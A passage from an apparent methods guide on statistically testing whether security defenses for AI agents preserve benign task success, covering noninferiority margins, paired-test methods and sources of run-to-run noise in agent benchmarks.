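The number of tasks in a benchmark limits how precisely a margin can be applied. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so each counts for about 1.03 percentage points. If each agent runs every task once, a five-point margin allows a net loss of four tasks (4.1 points) but not five (5.2 points), and a two-point margin allows a net loss of one task but not two. The banking suite has only 16 tasks, so a net loss of one task (6.25 points) already exceeds a five-point margin. Repeated runs produce finer scores, but they don't add new kinds of work. In any case, the confidence interval is much wider than the points for one task, and the margin largely determines how many tasks the evaluation needs.

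### Round numbers fixed in advance

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained language models to keep a correct answer when another model argues against it. They tested whether accuracy after a challenge stays within five points of accuracy without one. They fixed this five-point margin and the main challenger, GPT-5-mini, before running any further challengers, and committed to reporting the result either way. They argue that a margin chosen afterwards "would decide its own outcome". This justifies setting the margin in advance, but they don't explain why they chose five points.

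The trained model's interval ran from −1.5 to +6.1 points and the untrained model's from −28.8 to −13.5, so any margin from 2 to 28 points would have passed the trained model and failed the untrained one. Results are rarely this clear for defenses with small losses, so the verdict usually depends on whether the margin is, say, three points or five.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), a study of models that choose among options supplied by the calling program, lists a stricter margin of two points for its tests on text with typing errors. One claim in those tests is that training on such text does not lower accuracy on clean text. Two points is 40 of the 2,000 short requests per language in the study's main comparison, but less than two tasks on AgentDojo. A margin copied from a large classification benchmark may reflect what matters and still be impossible to test on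 a small agent benchmark.

### Margins based on noise

To set the largest acceptable loss, some researchers start from how much an unchanged system's results vary between runs. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for *Illusion*, a defense that protects groups of cooperating agents by adding fake messages between them. The fake messages make it hard for an attacker who reads the traffic to tell which agents really depend on each other, but they might also confuse the agents. To check for this, the researchers ran 100 test questions from each of three benchmarks ten times with the defense and ten times without it, using two models and three arrangements of agents.

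They set the margin at five points before the test. As a control, they compared two independent sets of ten runs without the defense. The true difference between these sets is zero, but the 95% interval still extended up to 3.2 points to either side. A five-point margin leaves some room for this noise, but with a two-point margin, an unchanged system would have failed in the noisier settings even if the observed difference had been exactly zero.

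With that margin, Cheung and colleagues established noninferiority in 16 of 18 settings. The other two, both on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, were inconclusive. Their estimated losses were 2.0 and 2.2 points, with lower bounds of −5.7 and −6.5. Both would have passed with a margin of seven points.

The control shows that a five-point test is feasible, but 8 and 20 points also lie above the noise, so it doesn't establish that a five-point loss is tolerable. The flat margin also has very different consequences across the settings. On grade-school mathematics, one version of the system answered 94.5% of questions correctly without the defense, so a five-point loss would nearly double its errors. On GPQA, another version answered 27.2% correctly without the defense, so the same loss would remove almost a fifth of its correct answers. Cheung and colleagues also use 0.05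 as the limit for how much the wording of the outputs changes, but that is measured on a different scale, and there is no obvious reason for the two limits to be the same number.

The margin during development was 0.10, because there were only 30 questions and the confidence interval was about 1.8 times as wide as in the final test. This is harmless for a preliminary screen, since the final test returned to the stricter limit. Widening the margin in the final test whenever the interval is wider would give evaluators a looser limit for using fewer tasks.

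Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, went further and computed the margin from the noise. Operon-S1 is an add-on for a biomedical research agent. A small model answers questions about the agent's progress, such as whether it has enough evidence to stop, and sends it reminders. The researchers wanted to know whether the add-on saves effort without making the answers worse. They scheduled five rounds of the original agent on each benchmark, although most benchmarks ended up with fewer, and set

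margin = 2.8 × s / √R,

where s is the standard deviation of the agent's overall score between rounds and R is the number of usable rounds. One benchmark had only a single usable round, so it got no margin and no verdict. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which come from the calculation of statistical power. A true difference of 2.8 standard errors is one that an ordinary two-sided test at 5% detects about 80% of the time. Hou and colleagues state openly that they use this power quantity as a margin.

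Their evaluation included a control that recorded the agent's progress but never intervened. The table shows this control's results on the four benchmarks with pass/fail scoring and a margin. Two of the margins are recomputed here from the rounded standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rounds of the original agent | Margin, in points | Lower bound for the inactive control | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
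| SeqQA | 600 | 2 | 0.23 | −0.5 | no |
| seqqa2 | 400 | 3 | 1.1 | −0.9 | yes |
| protocolqa2 | 125 | 5 | 2.6 | −6.1 | no |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 2 | 2.8 | −9.2 | no |

The control, an add-on that does nothing, also failed on a fifth benchmark, which uses a 100-point rubric. It therefore failed four of the five tests, including SeqQA, where it scored 0.4 points higher than the original agent. Four of the five active add-ons also failed on SeqQA, although none of their lower bounds was below −1.1 points, a loss that few users would notice.

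The formula explains the odd result. With two rounds, the standard deviation is the difference between the two scores divided by √2, so the margin is 1.4 times that difference. A difference of one task gives the margins in the table, 0.23 points on SeqQA and 2.8 points on BixBench-Verified-50. The SeqQA margin would have been zero if the two rounds had tied, and about 1.2 points if they had differed by five tasks. One accidental success in a baseline run can therefore change the largest acceptable loss.

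A more serious problem is that the formula sets a looser margin for a noisier benchmark, so an evaluator who uses unstable tasks or an erratic checker can accept larger losses. Running more baseline rounds makes the margin stricter. For the same standard deviation, ten rounds give less than half the margin that two rounds give. Neither the noise nor the number of rounds affects how much a failed analysis harms a biologist. The formula does prevent evaluators from picking a convenient margin for each benchmark, but so does a fixed margin chosen beforehand.

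If an unchanged agent would often fail the test because of noise, the evaluator needs more tasks or more runs. If neither is feasible, the evaluator can report the smallest loss that the data rule out and say that it is larger than the acceptable loss. According to the FDA guidance, large heart-disease trials rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the old drug's effect, partly because a stricter requirement would make the trials too big to run. An evaluator who similarly accepts a larger loss for practical reasons should say so.

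### What to write down before the runs

The evaluator should put the plan in a dated record that others can check, such as a public registry or a repository with a visible history. The table gives an example using the costs worked out above.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Margin | 2 percentage points of benign utility |
| Reason | The break-even loss is 3.1 points after running costs, and the developer has changed models for gains of 3 points. The margin is below both. |
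| Error rate | One-sided 5%: the lower end of the 90% interval must be above −2 |
| Primary measure | Share of 600 email and calendar tasks completed with no attack present; runs that the defense ends count as failures |
| Changes | Any new margin appears beside the original, with the date, the reason and the verdict under each |

The primary measure needs the most detail, because a vague entry leaves room to choose among scores later. An agent's results might include a score for each suite, a score with partial credit and a score after retries, and one of them may pass by luck. Cheng and colleagues fixed such choices along with their margin, including the rule that an answer the program could not read counts as wrong. The reason for the margin should be specific to the agent, since a loss of two points may be acceptable for a scheduling assistant but too much for one that files insurance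 claims. It should also account for any defenses that will be added later, because several acceptable losses can add up to an unacceptable one.

The margin may need to change after a pilot. If the undefended agent completes 40% of the tasks instead of the expected 80%, for example, a five-point margin becomes twice as large in relative terms. Changing the margin then is reasonable if nobody has yet seen results for the defended agent. Hou and colleagues disclose departures from their plan well. They list each one, often with the time it happened, and identify the runs it affected.

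If the evaluator changes the margin after seeing the results, the verdict under the new margin is exploratory, even if the new margin is better justified. Brom and Weigang, who label each of their main claims by its status, use "exploratory" for analyses that they decided on after seeing data or did not register. The evaluator should still report the verdict under the original margin first, along with the full interval, so that readers who would accept a different loss can apply their own limit.

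## Testing the difference when each task is run once

In the simplest design, the evaluator fixes the tasks, scoring rules and margin, then runs the undefended and the defended agent once on every task and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. The evaluator then calculates a lower bound for D and compares it with −m. Several methods can be used to calculate this bound. Their results are nearly the same with a few hundred tasks, but on a small benchmark some of them confirm noninferiority on very little evidence.

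### The two-by-two table

Suppose both agents run the same 300 tasks, with these results:

| | Defended agent passes | Defended agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent passes | 230 | 16 (losses) | 246 |
| Undefended agent fails | 12 (gains) | 42 | 54 |
| Total | 242 | 58 | 300 |

The undefended agent scores 82.0% and the defended agent 80.7%. The 230 tasks that both pass and the 42 that both fail add nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the 28 discordant tasks:

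difference = (gains − losses) / n = (12 − 16) / 300 = −1.3 points.

To find the standard error, count each gain as +1, each loss as −1 and every other task as 0. The variance of these numbers is the discordance rate minus the square of the difference, so

standard error = √(discordance rate − difference²) / √n.

The discordance rate is 28/300, or 9.3%, which gives a standard error of 1.76 points. For a one-sided test at 5%, the lower bound is the difference minus 1.645 standard errors, or about −4.2 points. The defense passes if the margin is five points but fails if it is three. The failure is inconclusive because the interval runs from −4.2 to +1.6 points, so the defense may well reduce performance by less than three points.

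A common error is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two scores' variances. The standard error rises to 3.18 points and the lower bound falls to about −6.6, so the same data no longer support the five-point claim. The unpaired formula counts differences in task difficulty as noise, even though both agents ran the same tasks. An unpaired comparison would need about 980 tasks per agent to match the precision of these 300 pairs.

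Readers can't do the paired calculation from the two scores alone. Scores of 82.0% and 80.7% on 300 tasks could come from 4 losses and no gains, which gives a lower bound of −2.4 points, or from 58 losses and 54 gains, which gives −7.1. Reporting all four counts takes one line and lets readers compute the bound. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so related tasks or repeated runs need a different standard error.

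### Why McNemar's test can't establish noninferiority

McNemar's test tests only whether losses and gains are equally likely. Its exact version treats each of the 28 discordant tasks as a fair coin flip, and with 16 losses and 12 gains it gives a p-value of 0.57.

The calculation uses neither the margin nor the total number of tasks. The same 28 discordant tasks give the same p-value on a benchmark of any size, while the loss that the data can rule out changes greatly:

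| Tasks | Losses and gains | McNemar p-value | Difference, in points | Lower bound, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 and 12 | 0.57 | −4.0 | −12.7 |
| 300 | 16 and 12 | 0.57 | −1.3 | −4.2 |
| 1,000 | 16 and 12 | 0.57 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

With a five-point margin, the defense fails on 100 tasks and passes easily on 1,000, and nothing in the p-value distinguishes the two cases.

McNemar's test is a special case of a noninferiority test. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, note that Nam's score test, the standard one for paired noninferiority, reduces to McNemar's statistic when the margin is zero. To confirm noninferiority with that margin, an evaluator would have to show that the defense improves the agent's performance. Failing to show an improvement does not rule out a loss of five points.

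Some versions of McNemar's test also produce needlessly large p-values. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates, with 10 to 100 pairs each. At a nominal 5% significance level, the exact version found a nonexistent difference only 2.0% of the time on average, and a version with a "continuity correction" only 1.9%. They recommend neither and prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in their calculations. In the 300-task example, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the exact version.

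This excess caution normally makes a test safer, because it prevents false discoveries. But it makes the test riskier when an evaluator treats "no significant difference" as evidence that the defense is harmless, because the test will rarely detect a real loss in performance. The two cautious versions are also common in software. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that uses the exact version below 25 discordant items and the continuity correction otherwise.

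### Methods that use the margin

The simplest noninferiority test is the Wald test, one of two that Liu, Hsueh and colleagues (2001), in *Tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data*, investigated. It divides the distance between the observed difference and −m by the standard error from the table:

z = (difference + m) / standard error.

With a five-point margin, z = (−1.33 + 5) / 1.76 = 2.08, and the one-sided p-value is 0.019. With a three-point margin, z is 0.95 and the p-value is 0.17. The lower bound of −4.2 leads to the same conclusions, since it is above −5 but below −3.

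*tostmcc* (Dinno, 2025) documents a Stata command for the Wald test. Its default margin is 0.1, or ten percentage points, so an evaluator who forgets to set the margin gets a very lenient test. The command also accepts a margin in standard errors, which has the same drawback as other margins based on noise. It tests for equivalence and reports two z statistics, but a noninferiority test needs only the one for the lower limit. The R script in MRC CBU's *Equivalence test for McNemar's test* outputs only one overall result for equivalence, so it is unsuitable here.

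The Wald test calculates its standard error from the observed losses and gains. But the hypothesis being tested is that the defense lowers the success rate by m points, and if that were true, the expected numbers of losses and gains would be different. The score method in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions* (Tango, 1998) therefore calculates the standard error from the loss rate and gain rate that best fit the data among all pairs that differ by exactly m.

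*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a closed formula. With b losses, c gains and a margin m, let

- A = 2n
- B = −(b + c) − (2n + b − c)m
- C = b × m(1 + m)

The best-fitting loss rate is then (√(B² − 4AC) − B) / (2A), and the gain rate is m lower. In the example with a five-point margin, A = 600, B = −58.2 and C = 0.84, so the loss rate is 7.9% and the gain rate is 2.9%. The discordance rate is now 10.9%, and the same formula as before gives a standard error of 1.88 points instead of 1.76. The test statistic is 3.67 / 1.88 = 1.95, with a p-value of 0.026. Tango's lower bound, here −4.4 points, is the difference at which the statistic equals 1.645, which a computer finds by trial and error.

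Newcombe's interval for paired proportions, also from 1998, starts from a separate interval for each agent's score. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, give the full formula and use it to compare two ways of running robot-control models. The starting point is the Wilson interval, a score interval for a single success rate. Let x be the distance from the defended agent's score down to its lower Wilson limit, y the distance from the undefended agent's score up to its upper limit, and φ the correlation between the two agents' results, slightly reduced as a precaution. Then

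lower bound = difference − √(x² − 2φxy + y²).

In the example, x is 4.02 points, y is 3.36 and φ is 0.68, so the bound is −1.33 − 3.00, or about −4.3 points. The middle term accounts for the pairing. If the agents' results were uncorrelated, φ would be zero and the bound would fall to −6.6.

These methods all rely on normal approximations. An exact test instead adds up the probabilities of possible results. McNemar's exact test can treat each discordant task as a coin flip, because gains and losses are equally likely if the defense makes no difference. But if the defense lowers performance by m points, the expected share of gains among discordant tasks depends on the unknown discordance rate. With a five-point loss, gains make up 23% of the discordant tasks if 9.3% of all tasks are discordant, but 37.5% if 20% are. *Unconditional exact tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary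 endpoints* (Hsueh, Liu and Chen, 2001) therefore proposes an exact test that doesn't hold the number of discordant tasks fixed. For each possible discordance rate, the test adds up the probabilities of all combinations of gains and losses on n tasks that are at least as favorable to the defense as the observed one. The largest total is the p-value. This requires a computer but little computing time on a benchmark of ordinary size.

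The paired bootstrap estimates the lower bound by resampling instead of using a formula. A program draws 300 tasks at random, with replacement, from the original 300, keeps the two agents' results on each task together, and recalculates the difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the 5th percentile of the differences is the lower bound, here about −4.3. Chandrahas's library reports a 95% bootstrap interval with every paired comparison but has no noninferiority test, so the evaluator has to compare the lower end of the interval with −m.

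A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the loss is smaller than the margin. Many readers mistake a p-value for this kind of probability. The analysis needs a prior, which describes how plausible each set of true rates was before the data came in. One simple prior treats every division of the tasks among the four cells of the table as equally plausible, which amounts to adding one task to each cell. With this prior, the probability that the defense lowers the success rate by less than five points is about 98%, and by less than three points, about 83%. A prior based on the assumption that defenses are usually harmless would help the defense pass, so the evaluator should choose a neutral prior. The evaluator should choose this prior and a probability threshold, such as 95%, along with the margin.

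### Comparing the observed difference with the margin

The lower bound has to be within the margin, not just the observed loss. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) checked only the observed loss in a preregistered test. REFLEX saves computation, but as with a defense, the test is whether the modified agent still completes its tasks. A fast decision model called Jev handles routine choices, such as which tool to use, and passes the rest to a large language model. Wu and Lim ran 100 tasks with and without Jev, using three different large models. Their rule accepted the change if the observed difference was at least −2 points.

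| Large model | Passed without Jev | Passed with Jev | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91 | 95 | +4 | −1.0 to +9.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 98 | −2 | −5.0 to 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 | 86 | 0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

All three met the rule. But the interval for Kimi extends to a loss of five points, so the data don't establish that its loss is below two. Kimi's result was also exactly at the limit, and it would have failed the rule with one more lost task.

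The rule doesn't account for chance. Suppose a change never produces gains and makes the agent fail 2% of the tasks it would otherwise pass. On 100 tasks, this change would meet the rule 68% of the time, although a proper test at this margin should pass it no more than about 5% of the time. A change that lowers the pass rate by three points would meet the rule 42% of the time, and one that lowers it by five points would do so 12% of the time. More tasks would make the larger losses easier to detect, but a change whose true loss equals the margin would still pass about half the time.

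Wu and Lim acknowledge that the rule was not a formal noninferiority test. They also apply the stricter criterion to the lower bounds and report that Kimi doesn't meet it. Their introduction still describes success with all three models as within a "2-point non-inferiority margin", which is true only of the observed scores.

### Few discordant tasks

Wu and Lim count DeepSeek as a pass even under the stricter criterion, because its lower bound is zero. The agent passed the same 86 tasks and failed the same 14 with and without Jev. With no discordant tasks, every bootstrap sample had a difference of zero, so the interval shrank to a point. The Wald formula fails in the same way, because a discordance rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Either method would confirm noninferiority at any margin after only ten tasks if none of them were discordant.

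Seeing no losses in 100 tasks is good evidence, but it does not prove that losses never happen. If the change caused a loss on 3.6% of tasks, there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing none in 100. The exact bound at the 2.5% level is therefore −3.6 points, which is too low to support the two-point claim. The bound at the 5% level, −3.0 points, is also too low.

The next table compares the methods on the 300-task example and on these two cases from Wu and Lim. All bounds are in percentage points.

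| Method | 300 tasks, 16 losses, 12 gains (5% level) | Same data (2.5% level) | Kimi: 100 tasks, 2 losses, no gains (2.5%) | DeepSeek: 100 tasks, none discordant (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −4.2 | −4.8 | −4.7 | 0 |
| Paired bootstrap | −4.3 | −4.7 or −5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Newcombe | −4.3 | −4.9 | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Tango | −4.4 | −5.02 | −7.0 | −3.7 |
| Bayesian, neutral prior | −4.3 | −4.9 | −6.1 | −2.9 |

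With 28 discordant tasks, the methods differ by a few tenths of a point. For Kimi, which has only two, the Wald and bootstrap bounds are at least two points more favorable than Tango's and Newcombe's. An exact bound on Kimi's loss rate is 7.0%, which also suggests that the published interval, whose lower end is −5.0, is too narrow.

Small disagreements between methods can still matter near the margin. At the 2.5% level, the 300-task example passes a five-point margin with the Wald and Newcombe bounds but fails by 0.02 points with Tango's. The bootstrap result can depend on the random draws, because the resampled differences move in steps of a third of a point and the percentile falls close to the boundary between two steps. An evaluator who tried every method and reported the most favorable one could therefore turn a fail into a pass, so the plan should name the method as well as the margin.

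Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied how normal approximations, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, behave in small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For a single model on 100 questions, the normal 95% interval missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They also simulated two models answering the same questions. On small evaluations, the paired normal and bootstrap intervals both contained the true difference much less often than they should, while a paired Bayesian interval contained it close to the intended share of the time.

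The normal interval probably performs better for testing a defense than these simulations suggest. Bowyer and colleagues drew the two models' success rates independently between 0 and 100%, so the models differed by 33 percentage points on average. A defended agent is usually much closer to the undefended one. In additional simulations with equal success rates, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals performed very similarly, and the normal interval did worse than the Bayesian one as the gap grew. The main comparison also favors the Bayesian method because the simulated rates came from the same prior that the analysis assumed. This guarantees the right coverage on average. With other priors, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were somewhat too wide on small evaluations but still generally did at least as well as the normal ones. The paired simulations did not include Tango's or Newcombe's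 interval.

Hengelbrock and colleagues did test Tango's method. Their work grew out of a trial of whether video assessments of stroke patients were about as good as assessments on the ward, in which each patient had both on the same day. They simulated samples of 20 to 507 patients, with 10,000 data sets for each scenario. When no data were missing and the true loss equaled the margin, Tango's method and a Wald-type interval both wrongly confirmed noninferiority close to the intended 5% of the time. Their settings imply that 16% to 32% of the pairs were discordant, so a sample of 100 had at least 16 discordant pairs on average, which would explain why their results seem to contradict those of Bowyer and colleagues. A defense that rarely changes the agent's behavior may produce only two or three discordant pairs on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The number of discordant tasks is therefore a better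 guide to whether the approximation is safe than the total number of tasks.

None of these methods can correct for tasks that are too hard to reveal a loss. In one of the robot experiments by Sujit and colleagues, a model failed all 100 attempts at putting a spoon in a drawer under each setting. Newcombe's 90% interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to +2.6 points, inside their three-point equivalence margin. That interval is reasonable for 100 pairs with no discordant results, but it is not evidence that the faster setting preserves performance.

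### A reasonable default

Tango's score interval is the best default when each agent runs each task once. It uses the margin in its standard error, gives a sensible bound when there are no discordant tasks, and always agrees with the matching test. According to Hengelbrock and colleagues, Nam's version of the test has become a standard for paired noninferiority trials. If Tango's interval is unavailable, Newcombe's is a good substitute because it can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

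When only a few tasks are discordant, Tango's bound can be slightly too favorable, so the evaluator should also run the exact unconditional test and claim noninferiority only if both methods support it. For 100 tasks with no discordant results, Tango's bound at the 5% level is −2.6 points, but a defense that causes a loss on 2.7% of tasks would show no losses in 6.5% of evaluations, more than the intended 5%. The Wald formula is still useful for planning and for checking a published table by hand. The bootstrap is more useful for scores with partial credit, which don't fit into a two-by-two table.

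For the 300-task example, a complete report might read: "The undefended agent passed 246 of 300 tasks and the defended agent passed 242, with 16 losses and 12 gains. The difference was −1.3 points, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of −4.4 points by Tango's method. This meets the five-point margin set in advance, but it would not meet a three-point margin, or a five-point margin at the stricter 2.5% level."

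## How much results change between identical runs

In the 300-task example, the two agents had different results on 28 tasks, with 16 losses and 12 gains. The defense may not have caused any of these differences. An undefended agent that runs the same tasks twice will also pass some only the first time and others only the second.

How often two identical runs disagree on a task depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time. If it passes a task with probability p, two runs disagree on that task with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and one half for a task it passes half the time. If two runs of the undefended agent disagree on 9.3% of the 300 tasks, as the defended and undefended agents did, the standard error of the difference in their pass rates is again about 1.8 points. Rerunning an unchanged agent could therefore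 easily produce the 1.3-point loss.

### From one token to a different outcome

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so evaluators often use zero, hoping to get identical results from identical runs.

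Hosted models' outputs still vary between identical runs at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the long sums inside the model. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the token probabilities, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks.

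Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With modified code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The modified code took 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload, and it helps only evaluators who run the model themselves. Its results still depend on the type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

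In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much hardware can change a score by running four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups with different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the mathematics test AIME'24 and 1.04 points on MATH500, another mathematics test. The larger figure is partly due to AIME'24 having only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points, but this format doubles memory use and running time.

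Small differences have more opportunities to affect the result when a model runs as an agent, because everything it writes becomes part of what it reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which a coding agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". One agent searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

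Such splits come early. For one agent, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, still near the start of the run. Most splits are harmless if the agent can solve the task in several ways, but they can affect the outcome on tasks where only some approaches work.

An agent's tools and environment also add variation. A website may respond slowly, a search may return new results, or a program may run out of memory. AgentDojo avoids most of this by simulating its tools, but tests on live services can't. Providers can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names, but they had no control over the model build, server load or routing behind each name.

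### Repeated runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported software problem and automated tests check the fix. They ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The table shows each of the 12 configurations' average score and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

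| Model | Agent program | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

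The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of the six configurations and never lower than at the recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the apparent increases may be chance, but these results give no evidence that temperature zero makes scores more stable. Temperature zero can also change the agent's performance. DeepSWE-preview scored 11.0 points lower at temperature zero with one agent program and 15.2 points lower with the other. The evaluator should therefore use the temperature of the deployed product.

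Many tasks were solved in some runs but not in others. In five attempts at the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it had mixed results on 37.4%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent had mixed results on 27.1%. On any of these tasks, a defended agent can do worse or better than an undefended one by chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. This assumes 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. Between the lowest and highest standard deviations they observed, the number of runs needed ranges from 2 to 13 for a two-point difference and from 8 to 51 for a one-point difference.

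These numbers cover only the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks, not the uncertainty about whether other tasks would give the same result. Scores on a smaller benchmark also vary more between runs. If AgentDojo's 97 tasks were as unstable as these, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The score of an agent that passes nearly every task would vary less.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in much more depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six average scores. When they compared two combinations on three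 runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Retraining a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation came from the agents' work.

A benchmark needs far fewer runs than this because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out across tasks. The study is a warning mainly for developers who try a defense on one or two favorite workflows and judge by eye whether the agent got worse.

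### Memory limits and time of day

The computers that run the tests can also shift a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor allocation, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher without a cap, partly because fewer tasks crashed and partly because some agents began by installing large software packages, which requires plenty of memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

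Anthropic recommends a limit of about three times the benchmark's specification, partly because the score at that level did not differ significantly from the score under the strictest limit (p = 0.40). This result doesn't rule out an effect, because scores across the moderate range of limits differed by almost two points, as much as a strict margin for benign utility would allow. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure this.

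It recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. An evaluator can match them by running the defended and undefended agents on the same machines with the same limits. Even then, a defense that runs its own detector next to the agent can use up some of the agent's memory. As with rate limits, the resulting failures count against the defense if the deployed product has the same memory limit.

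### Choices inside the test harness

The test harness is the program that gives the agent its tasks and tools and records the results. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that an accidental detail of a harness can change many results. In the 400 cases they used from Agent Security Bench, the agent has two ordinary tools and one that belongs to an attacker. The harness collects the tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on a number called the hash seed. Python picks this seed at random each time it starts unless the user sets it. The seed determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

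The researchers ran the models on a server set up to give identical outputs for identical inputs, and repeated runs with the same seed matched on every case. For Llama-3.1-8B, using a different seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts. The attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly canceled out.

The 17% figure is for verdicts on attack success, so it doesn't estimate how many benign results would change. But an agent also reads a tool list on benign tasks, and some models favor whichever tool comes first, so the order of the list could affect those results too.

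Putting the tools in alphabetical order stops the variation but introduces a bias. In this benchmark, the attackers' tools have names that start with a capital letter, so they are sorted ahead of tools with lowercase names. In alphabetical order, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 118 in reverse order. Bounite and Iklassov instead give each case its own random order, generated from a recorded key, and average over several keys.

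Tool names may matter as well. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, added threatening words to the name and description of an ordinary AgentDojo tool without changing what it does. They ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each combination of user task and injection. The attack success rate barely changed (−0.5 points, 95% interval −3.7 to +2.5), but the share of completed user tasks did:

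| User tasks | Change after renaming, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Need the renamed tool | −5.36 | −10.00 to −0.71 |
| Do not need it | +5.24 | +3.51 to +7.03 |

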